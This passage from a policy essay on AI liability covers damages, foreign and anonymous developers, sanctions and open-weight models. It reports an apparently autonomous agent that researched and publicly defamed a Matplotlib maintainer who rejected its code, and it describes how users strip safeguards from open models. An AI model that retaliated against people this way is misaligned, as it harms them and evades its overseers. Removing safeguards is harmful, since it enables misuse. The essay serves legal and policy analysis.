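A court would struggle to estimate the risk, however. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the right award would be $18 billion instead of $1.8 billion, and no jury could tell which chance was right from a minor accident without good tests of the system. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom be acceptable. If the minor accident had done $20 million of damage, an award of $1.8 billion would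 be 90 times that.

Developers might also learn to prevent only the small accidents. A filter that stopped an agent from making embarrassing mistakes in public could save its developer large punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil sees this problem and would impose larger punitive damages for harms whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That's sensible, but somebody would have to know which harms those were, and the method fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

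### When stricter liability hurts the people it protects

Making developers pay more also costs their customers money. Mark Geistfeld, who teaches law at New York University, has long pointed out that strict product liability works partly as compulsory insurance that customers buy with the product, because the manufacturer adds its expected damages to the price. If lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver compensation, customers may pay more for this insurance than it's worth to them. They could be better off with a negligence rule and their own ordinary health or property insurance.

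The figures give him some support. Shavell cites a 2002 study by the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin, which found that victims received only 42% of what American defendants paid out. At that rate, a user who got $100 in compensation would indirectly have paid about $238 in liability costs.

Geistfeld's objection is strongest for ordinary losses to a developer's own customers. A small business that uses an AI bookkeeper might well prefer a cheaper service and its own insurance against mistakes. The objection is much weaker for bystanders, who don't choose the product or benefit from its lower price. It is also weak for catastrophes, since people can't easily buy insurance against those either. The objection therefore supports a narrower rule: strict liability for harm to outsiders and very large harms, with negligence or contracts covering routine losses between a developer and its customers.

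Strict liability could also hurt outsiders, since in the example it made the developer with $400 billion less careful than a negligence rule did. It may still protect them better overall, depending on how much money the developer has and how well courts can recognise reasonable care in training an AI model.

Criminal penalties can deter developers who could not pay for the harm, because executives can be imprisoned however little money the company has. Shavell suggests them for people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at risk, and the Hawley–Murphy bill includes some. The threat of prison deters managers most when the law clearly defines what is prohibited. If the law is vague, the threat may only drive cautious people out of the job.

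### Harms that no payment can repair

Damages for a death may still deter a company if they are large enough. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when deciding which safety measures to fund. If damages were set at that amount, Anthropic's $122 billion in cash would run out after about 9,400 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would therefore cost it no more cash than one that killed ten thousand.

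Other harms have no sensible price. If an AI system helped somebody publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, neither damages nor an injunction would stop the instructions from being public. Many of the people at risk wouldn't have been born yet, so they couldn't sue.

Human extinction is the extreme case, and AI companies take it seriously enough to mention it to investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. Such estimates are guesses, but nobody has good grounds for treating the risk as zero.

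With no court left to award damages, *q* would be zero. Compulsory insurance, joint liability and catastrophe bonds wouldn't change this, because each pays out after the event. Weil's punitive damages could help only if a smaller accident came first and a court interpreted it correctly.

The people who run AI companies would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and presumably they don't want to. This gives them a real incentive to be careful that doesn't depend on the law, but it is far too small. An executive who accepts a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and influence is considering only their own life, or perhaps their family's, and ignoring the same risk to about eight billion other people. Competition weakens the incentive further, since each company's leaders can tell themselves that a rival would build the system anyway. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said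 he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and robots until he decided that it was happening with or without him.

For harms like these, the decision that matters is whether to build or release the system at all, and it has to rest on what people can find out about the system beforehand. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations or monitoring show that more testing is needed. According to EconoTimes, the prospectus also says that such a decision could damage the company's competitive position and customer relationships.

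## Developers who are abroad or unknown

Financial penalties deter a developer only if someone can collect them. A company that keeps its assets in China may have little to fear from an Italian or American court, and a developer that nobody can identify has little to fear from any court. Neither problem is unusual. Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so for most of the world's people the developer is abroad.

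### Four stages

A victim who wants damages from a foreign company first has to show that the court has *jurisdiction*, meaning legal power over the company. American courts usually ask whether the company deliberately did business in the state where the victim is suing. The victim then has to *serve* the papers, or deliver them in a way the law recognises. China doesn't accept service by post from abroad, so the victim has to send translated papers through a government office there, which can take a year or more. To win a *judgment*, the victim then has to prove the case if the company turns up, though the court can usually decide without the company if it doesn't.

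The last stage is enforcement. A court can seize only assets within its jurisdiction, so a victim who can't find any of the company's assets there has to ask a court in another country to recognise the judgment. Chinese courts have recognised some American judgments since 2017, but no treaty obliges them to. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages but generally refuse to collect foreign fines, which is a particular problem for European regulators.

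In Shavell's model, all four stages affect *s*, the chance that a harmed party sues successfully. As an invented example, suppose the victim has an 80% chance of establishing jurisdiction, then a 90% chance of serving the papers, a 70% chance of winning and a 20% chance of collecting abroad. The chance of succeeding at all four stages is about 10%, so a developer that caused $50 million of harm would expect to pay about $5 million. If it had assets in the victim's own country and the chance of collecting were 90%, it would expect to pay about $23 million. A developer can therefore lose at the first three stages and still have little reason to be careful, because the victim is unlikely to collect.

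### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, topped the American app charts. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied on 29 January that it hadn't entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's data protection law didn't apply to it.

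The law covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Garante found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and that existing users could log in, so it rejected the company's argument. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and warned that ignoring the order could lead to fines and a criminal penalty. The Garante took two days to establish jurisdiction and issue the order, much less time than a lawsuit usually takes.

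Getting DeepSeek to obey was harder. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it, and that the website still worked. More than ten months after the order, officials at a different Italian regulator typed a greeting in Italian into the chatbot and got a reply.

Those officials worked for the competition and consumer authority, which had opened its own case in April 2025 because it thought DeepSeek wasn't properly warning users that the chatbot could make things up. This time DeepSeek cooperated. AGCM (2025), the authority's decision, notes that the company attended a hearing and offered binding commitments, although it had no premises outside China. DeepSeek promised to display permanent warnings in Italian and show translated terms of use to anyone with an Italian IP address.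 It also promised to try to make its models make things up less often, by filtering their training data more carefully and training them further on specialised questions and answers.

DeepSeek promised Italy's consumer authority that it would improve its service for Italian users, even though the Garante, the country's data protection authority, had forbidden it to process their data. It may have cooperated with the consumer authority because accepting the warnings let it keep operating in Italy, while obeying the Garante would have meant leaving.

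*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Garante's ban was still in force in late January 2026. The consumer authority closed its case by accepting DeepSeek's commitments. DeepSeek had 120 days to comply before it risked a fine, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

South Korea got more from DeepSeek than Europe did, and sooner. The company admitted within days that it had overlooked Korean law, and on 15 February 2025 it withdrew its app from Korean stores at the regulator's suggestion. It then named a local representative, let users keep their prompts out of its training data, added age checks and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company. The app returned after about ten weeks. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek feared the Korean regulator more, because the regulator had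 once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and that DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff and a dozen regulators to answer, so disorganisation may explain some of the delay in Europe.

The Korean case shows that a country can put pressure on a developer that has no assets there. But nearly all the changes DeepSeek made in Korea were to how it handled people's data. Of all its concessions, its promise in Italy to reduce invented answers comes closest to changing how the model behaves, but the Italian authority's description of that promise includes no target that anyone could check.

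### Unpaid fines and bad drywall

American companies can be just as hard to reach from Europe. Clearview AI, based in New York, built a facial-recognition database from photographs it found online and sells access mainly to police forces. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million. According to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024), Clearview couldn't appeal because it had never objected to the decision. The company has said it has no office or customers in the EU. Several other European regulators had already fined it or ordered it to delete Europeans' data. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) put the total penalties at roughly €100 million and found that Clearview had paid nothing.

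The regulators won at every stage except the last. Their next step may be to threaten individuals instead of the company. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face personal liability and even jail. noyb says the danger would be greatest if they travelled to Europe. That might worry executives with family or business there, but others can stay in America.

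American homeowners had more success against a Chinese maker of drywall, the plasterboard used for interior walls. They said that gas from Taishan Gypsum's boards corroded metal and ruined their appliances. In 2010 a federal judge in New Orleans ordered Taishan to pay seven Virginia families $2.6 million. Taishan argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over it, lost on appeal in 2014, and then stopped coming to court. One of the families' lawyers said they would pursue the company indefinitely, according to Global Gypsum's *Taishan Gypsum Co Ltd ordered not to do business in the US*.

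That July the judge found Taishan in contempt. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that he ordered it to pay $55,000 in penalties and fees and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States. If they disobeyed, they would forfeit a quarter of their profits for the year. Within months Taishan returned with new lawyers and offered to pay what it owed the seven families (Green Building Advisor, *Chinese Drywall Maker to Cough Up Tardy Payments*). It paid $3.2 million to get out of contempt and take part in later hearings, according to AP's *Order Outlines $3.2 Million Payments In Chinese Drywall Case*. In August 2019 it agreed to a $248 million settlement (WUSF, *$248 Million Settlement Reached With Chinese Drywall Maker*, 2019).

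Nobody outside Taishan can be sure why it settled, but it had ignored the first judgment for years and returned to the case soon after losing access to the American market. A fine of $55,000 can hardly explain that. The final judgment by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana released other parties along with Taishan, so the deal protected more than one company's future business.

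One rule fits both cases. A company with no assets in a country will pay a judgment there only if the judgment is less than what continuing to do business there is worth to it. The American construction market was big enough that staying in it was worth a lot to Taishan and its affiliates. Clearview had no European customers to lose, so staying in Europe was worth almost nothing to it.

*M* varies widely among AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell a lot in Europe, so they have good reason to answer European regulators. DeepSeek's chatbot was free in Italy, so losing Italian users cost it little revenue. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but only small shares in North America and Europe. A company in that position can do without Western markets.

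Even where the threat works, a case can take a long time. The drywall case lasted about ten years. The boards stayed the same throughout, but an AI developer would have replaced the offending model many times in that period.

### Someone local to sue

To address this problem, the EU's AI Act generally requires developers outside the EU that offer general-purpose models there to appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

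The data protection law has a similar requirement, and regulators can enforce it quickly because they only have to check whether a company has appointed a representative. DeepSeek had none when Italy banned it. In May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to name one, and a week later it appointed a firm in Vienna. Italy has since fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing its representative late (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

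A representative makes it much easier to deliver legal papers and ask questions, but doesn't necessarily have to pay compensation. In 2021 the High Court in London threw out a claim against the representative of an American data company because the representative wasn't liable for what the company had done.

The revised Product Liability Directive goes further. The developer remains liable, but the victim can also claim against others.

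| Party in the EU | When it is liable for a foreign developer's defective product | What it can do about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | It put the product on the EU market | Refuse to sell it, or ask for tests first |
| Authorised representative | The developer appointed it in writing | Resign |
| Warehousing and delivery firm | There is no importer or representative | Stop handling the product, which rarely matters for software |
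| Distributor | The victim can't identify any of the others, and the distributor doesn't name one of them or its own supplier within a month | Stop selling it |
| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, if it led buyers to think that it was the seller or controlled the seller | Remove the listing |

This works well for a robot vacuum cleaner that arrives in a container. It may not help someone who uses a foreign chatbot through the developer's own website, where there is probably no importer, distributor or marketplace. If the developer hasn't appointed a representative either, the victim would have to sue a company abroad. Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so if a foreign AI agent wrecked a business's servers, the business would have to rely on another law.

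None of these stand-ins can retrain the model, but an importer can prevent harm by refusing to sell it. Making the importer liable can therefore give a foreign developer a reason to reduce the risk. Suppose an importer could earn $1.5 million from a foreign system that has a 4% chance of causing $50 million of harm. Its expected liability is $2 million, so it should turn the system down. If the developer spends $0.5 million on a red team and shows that this has cut the risk to 1%, the importer's expected liability falls to $0.5 million. That leaves $1 million, enough to cover the red team and give both companies a profit.

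But this works only if the importer sees the red team's results, because otherwise it can't tell the safer system from the dangerous one. The importer must also be able to pay damages. A representative with a rented office and little money will probably sign up any developer who pays its fee, unless legislators require it to carry insurance.

American courts have sometimes reached a similar result without a new statute. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery had exploded and burned the woman who bought it, and the Hong Kong company that sold it through Amazon never appeared in court. A California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, partly because it might be the only company in the supply chain that she could reach and partly because it could press its suppliers to make safer goods.

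App stores could play the same role for AI. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider blocking it in Germany. Christakis and Raj are uneasy about asking private companies to settle a difficult legal question. App stores also have no control over websites, or over phones sold with the app already installed, as some Chinese phones are.

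### An agent whose operator nobody knew

Some developers are both abroad and hard to identify. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a temporary order against the company behind Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes. The company is based in the British Virgin Islands, which doesn't publish who owns the companies registered there. A victim might win a case against the company and still not know who ran it.

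In February 2026 an AI agent with no company's name attached submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom".

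Shambaugh gave his side the next day in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and connect to whichever AI models they like. He pointed out that no central organisation could shut such agents down. Whoever started this one was responsible in theory, but he didn't know who that was. Hugging Face had been in a similar position in July, until OpenAI came forward.

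The agent's operator came forward too, in mid-February, but anonymously (The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The operator explained the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software (Shambaugh's follow-up, copied in AI Incident Database, 2026). The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The agent had standing instructions that it was a "scientific programming God" and shouldn't back down. When it reported that people were angry, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running, which it did for six days after the attack.

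Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it. The main evidence that the agent acted alone is that it worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. Most of the other evidence comes from the operator, whom nobody could question. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt, and no public report since seems to have named anyone.

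The companies that developed the models were probably well known, but the deployer, who had chosen the agent's instructions and could have stopped it at any time, was unknown. Each developer saw only part of what the agent did, and a court might reasonably blame the deployer for telling it to behave like a god. A developer's legal exposure might therefore fail to protect the people who count on it.

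The outcome was very different when a named organisation made a mistake in the same affair. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. Within days, it retracted the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that this was how reputation should work, because more than 1,300 commenters knew who to be angry with.

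He could have tried to find the operator through the courts. American law lets a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to order companies such as GitHub, where the agent had its account, to hand over identifying information. Judges usually require a plausible claim first, since otherwise any company could unmask its critics by suing them. An operator has very little to fear from such a lawsuit, because it can cost far more than the victim could hope to recover and may turn up only a throwaway email address.

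### Sanctioning software that nobody controls

If nobody can find the people behind a piece of software, a government might try to act against the software itself. The United States did this with Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many people's cryptocurrency so outsiders can't tell whose money comes out. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or delete the main programs. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers.

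Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 the federal appeal court that had ruled against Taishan ten years earlier decided in their favour. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign people and organisations, but the judges held that the unchangeable programs weren't property, because nobody owned them or could stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

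The sanctions had some effect while they lasted, although the programs themselves kept running. GitHub took down the project's code, several companies blocked access to it, and deposits fell. Sanctioning software meant ordering everyone else to stay away from it, and law-abiding people were the most likely to obey. They included people with good reasons for privacy, such as one of the six plaintiffs, who had wanted to give money to Ukraine without Russian hackers finding out.

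Prosecutors had more success against the developers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges. Punishing them may have frightened other programmers, including some who write lawful privacy tools. It couldn't change what Tornado Cash did, because the developers no longer controlled it.

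Congress could override the court's ruling by passing a sanctions law that covers ownerless software. AI agents should also be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Thousands of computers around the world keep its Ethereum programs running, and no single owner can remove them. An agent needs a computer and a model to run on, and often a company supplies one or both and can cut off the agent's access.

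### Identity checks and their price

Shambaugh called for rules to identify AI agents, trace their owners, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce these rules. Hosting companies and payment firms could do much of the tracing. Banks already have to check who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do the same for foreign customers. If every company that sold access to a model kept verified names, a court could have found MJ Rathbun's operator by asking each one.

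The companies would then hold many identity documents, which could attract thieves. South Korea introduced a similar requirement for people in 2007, when it made large websites verify the identity of anyone who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the law the next year because it found no clear sign that the law had reduced illegal posts, and it noted that users had moved to foreign sites. Operators of AI agents could move abroad just as easily.

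An identifier for each agent could reveal less. It might work like a car's number plate, which the police can trace to the owner but other drivers can't. The agent would present a certificate to every site it used, and the certificate's issuer would disclose the operator's name only if a court ordered it to, so an honest operator would lose very little privacy.

A dishonest operator would leave the certificate off and let the agent pose as a person. Websites would then have to work out which of their unlabelled users were human. Suppose a site has a million unlabelled accounts and 1% of them belong to agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 9,500 agents and 19,800 people. If the site asked every flagged user to prove who they were, about two-thirds of those asked would be human. Some would be whistleblowers, or people hiding from a violent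 partner, who can't safely reveal their identity.

Making hosts liable for anonymous agents would have a similar drawback. If a host earns $60 a year from each account, and one anonymous account in 10,000 causes $1 million of harm, its expected liability is $100 per anonymous account. It would refuse every anonymous customer it couldn't check, even though 9,999 in 10,000 were harmless. That might be right for agents that can move money or attack computers, but it would be excessive for agents that only fix bugs in charting software.

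A host could instead become liable only if it left an agent running after a credible complaint. This wouldn't have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, but it might have ended the agent's activity well before six days, and nobody would have needed to know whose agent it was. The rule would need penalties for false complaints, or people would file them to get rid of rivals' agents. It also wouldn't cover an agent running on its owner's computer with a downloaded model, because no host or model company would be supplying that agent.

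## Open weights and the missing accountable party

Some AI developers publish their models' *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then copy the model, train it further or run it on their own computers, where no hosting company could switch it off. Many people call these models open source, although the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.

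The developer of an open-weight model may be well known and rich. Z.ai, the Beijing company that published the GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange and was worth about $65 billion that July. Someone harmed by the model would know whom to sue and might collect damages. But once the weights are public, the company has no access to the copies other people hold, so a court cannot make it fix them.

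### What publication changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies if someone finds a flaw.

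Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machine. It can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that open models can spread "beyond any central point that can take accountability". Z.ai, one of the leading publishers of open models, co-wrote that document with Concordia AI, a safety organisation.

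Later users can also remove a model's safeguards. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate software, so a user can leave them off. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but further training can undo that. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect, so a shop that trains a model on its product catalogue might make the model less safe without realising.

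A developer therefore has to take nearly all its precautions before publication. The prospect of a lawsuit can affect how it trains and tests the model and whether it publishes the weights. After publication, a sanction can take the developer's money or change what it does with its next model, but it can't change the published one. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could make a developer stop offering an open model for download, but existing copies would keep working. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 worldwide in June only because it had never published the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls on open models have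 to work at chokepoints other than the published weights.

### Four parties and a harmed customer

Suppose a large company publishes a model that usually tells people to ask a pharmacist before they mix medicines. Someone using a made-up name retrains it to give more direct answers and uploads the result to a hosting site. A firm with four employees and $200,000 in the bank builds a health app on the altered model. A customer asks the app whether she can take two drugs together. It says yes, she takes them, and she spends a month in hospital. Her losses come to $2 million.

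| Party | Can she identify it? | Can a court reach it? | Could it pay $2 million? | Could it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Yes | Yes, unless it is abroad | Yes | Perhaps, but only before publication |
| Person who altered the model | No | No | Probably not | Yes, by keeping the warnings |
| Hosting site | Yes | Usually | Probably | Partly, by checking or labelling uploads |
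| Small firm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by testing the app |

The person who removed the warnings may be the most to blame, but she can't find that person. The firm is the easiest to sue, but it can pay only a tenth of what she lost. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a similar case, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. Tran thinks that the company's liability would be relatively clear, but that the law hasn't settled whether the American developer would also be responsible.

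The original developer would say that the alteration caused the harm. Open weights make this unusually easy to check, because an expert could run the same question many times on both the original model and the altered one. If the original's answers also approved the two drugs, the developer's excuse would be weak. If they nearly always included advice to see a pharmacist, the customer would have to argue that the developer should have expected somebody to remove that advice. The comparison works only if the firm has kept the exact file and settings it used, which the law could require.

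The California Civil Code's rule against blaming an autonomous AI covers people who "modified" a system as well as its developers and users, so the person who altered the model couldn't use that excuse either. But the rule doesn't help the customer identify that person, and the developer and the firm could both still blame someone who will never appear in court. The hosting site may not have developed, modified or used the model, so the rule might not cover it.

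### Europe's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a model's *provider*, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from all three duties, but they still have to follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (European Commission guidelines, 2025).

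To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and let anyone use, alter and pass on the model for free. A research-only licence doesn't count, nor does one that requires large businesses to ask permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The developer may forbid particular dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add others to the list. Their providers have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. So developers of the most capable open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones, but far less ability to carry them out after release.

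The Commission also considers someone who alters a model to be a provider if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this means the alteration used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10^24 calculations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24. The person in the example might have used 10^20, which is 1/30,000 of that threshold.

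The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger. Teaching a model a new language could take far more computing than stopping it from refusing dangerous requests. A regulator could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only a guide. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the test and says that most alterations will fall below it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could take another view.

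The Act doesn't say who is responsible for an alteration below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though it changed nothing, unless the altered model goes on sale under someone else's name. Orrick suggests that providers protect themselves with contracts that require customers to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines. This advice is sensible for a company with a few dozen business customers but much less useful for one that gives its model to millions of strangers. If its licence restricted them too much, the company would also lose the open-source exemption.

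Compensation comes under a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a model as a hobby therefore owes nothing under the directive if the model hurts someone. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially, but the rules are so new that no court has decided this yet.

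The small firm in the example can't use the exclusion. If it builds a free model into an app it sells, it is liable for the app's defects, including any that came with the model. This gives customers somebody to sue and businesses a good reason to choose models carefully. But the party least able to pay bears the full cost, unless the original developer was acting commercially and the fault was already in its model.

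### Making the original developer pay

The original developer is often the only party that is both known and rich. It also chose to publish, knowing that people routinely strip the safeguards from open models. If it can foresee misuse, the argument goes, it should pay for the resulting harm, just as a company should pay if someone is hurt by explosives it left in an unlocked shed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a milder claim, that developers who want to publish weights should accept responsibility for building safeguards as part of being open.

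American courts have faced a similar question about machinery. In 1980 New York's highest court rejected a claim against the maker of a plastic-moulding machine that had injured a worker's hand. His employer had cut a hole in the safety gate, and the manufacturer knew about it. The court held that manufacturers don't have to design safety features that can't be bypassed. In 1998, after a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard. Courts in some other states are more willing to hold manufacturers liable for alterations they could have foreseen.

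Developers reply that liability for everything strangers do with a model would end open release and do little to make people safer. The economic argument for the first claim is fairly strong. Suppose a free model would be worth $50 million to the people who download it, would lead to $10 million of expected harm, and would bring its developer $3 million in publicity and new business. Publishing it would leave society $43 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $7 million, so it wouldn't publish. Unlike a company that sells access to its model, it couldn't raise its price to cover lawsuits.

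*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. If American liability law stopped American companies from publishing, users would probably download more Chinese models, whose developers have less to fear from American courts. This is a good argument against punishing the publication of a model no more dangerous than those already in circulation, but a poor defence of publishing the first open model that can do serious harm.

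The harm done by altered models is hard to measure. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes verifiable examples of harm from downstream developers as "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is so hard to prove that an alteration caused the harm. One serious exception is synthetic images of child sexual abuse, which Casper and colleagues report are now most commonly made with altered open image models.

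Whether liability would prevent such harm also depends on whether developers can build safeguards that still work after someone alters the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. An update to the previous report, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), called the techniques for reducing the risks of open models immature.

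The most promising technique is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their models resisted attempts to add the knowledge later, even with 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. However, Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering did little for gpt-oss. They think it works best for whole fields of science. It does much less to control simpler tendencies such as rudeness, and may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

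Under a negligence rule, a court would ask what the developer did before publication, including whether it filtered the data and tested the model with the safeguards removed. A developer that had taken reasonable care could publish without being liable for every misuse. The rule would give developers a reason to run the tests that are most informative about an open model. But it wouldn't help the customer in hospital if the developer had taken reasonable care.

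### Marginal risk and the shrinking gap

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate over open models should focus on *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with existing technology. A model that can help a criminal write a fraudulent email adds little danger if the criminal could already do it with a search engine or a closed chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too limited to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

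This is a fair way to judge a single release, but it can mislead when releases come every few weeks. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 attempts at some crime succeed with existing tools, and a new open model raises this to 22. Its developer can reasonably call the difference small. If nine more models each add another two, the number of successes doubles to 40, yet each of the ten developers can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. A regulator would have to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model.

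Kapoor and colleagues were also writing when open models were much less capable. Estimates of how far open models now trail the best closed models vary. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI notes that the four-month gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so it isn't trivial. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

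Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is likely more accurate.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. The institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A new hacking ability appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor and ban users. Some months later, anyone can get a similar ability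 from an open model without being monitored.

Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive them in an update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Suing Z.ai, which developed GLM 5.3, wouldn't take that ability away from anyone who had already downloaded the model. Sending out updates faster would protect Firefox's users, whoever was attacking them.

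### Inspection as a reason to rely on a model

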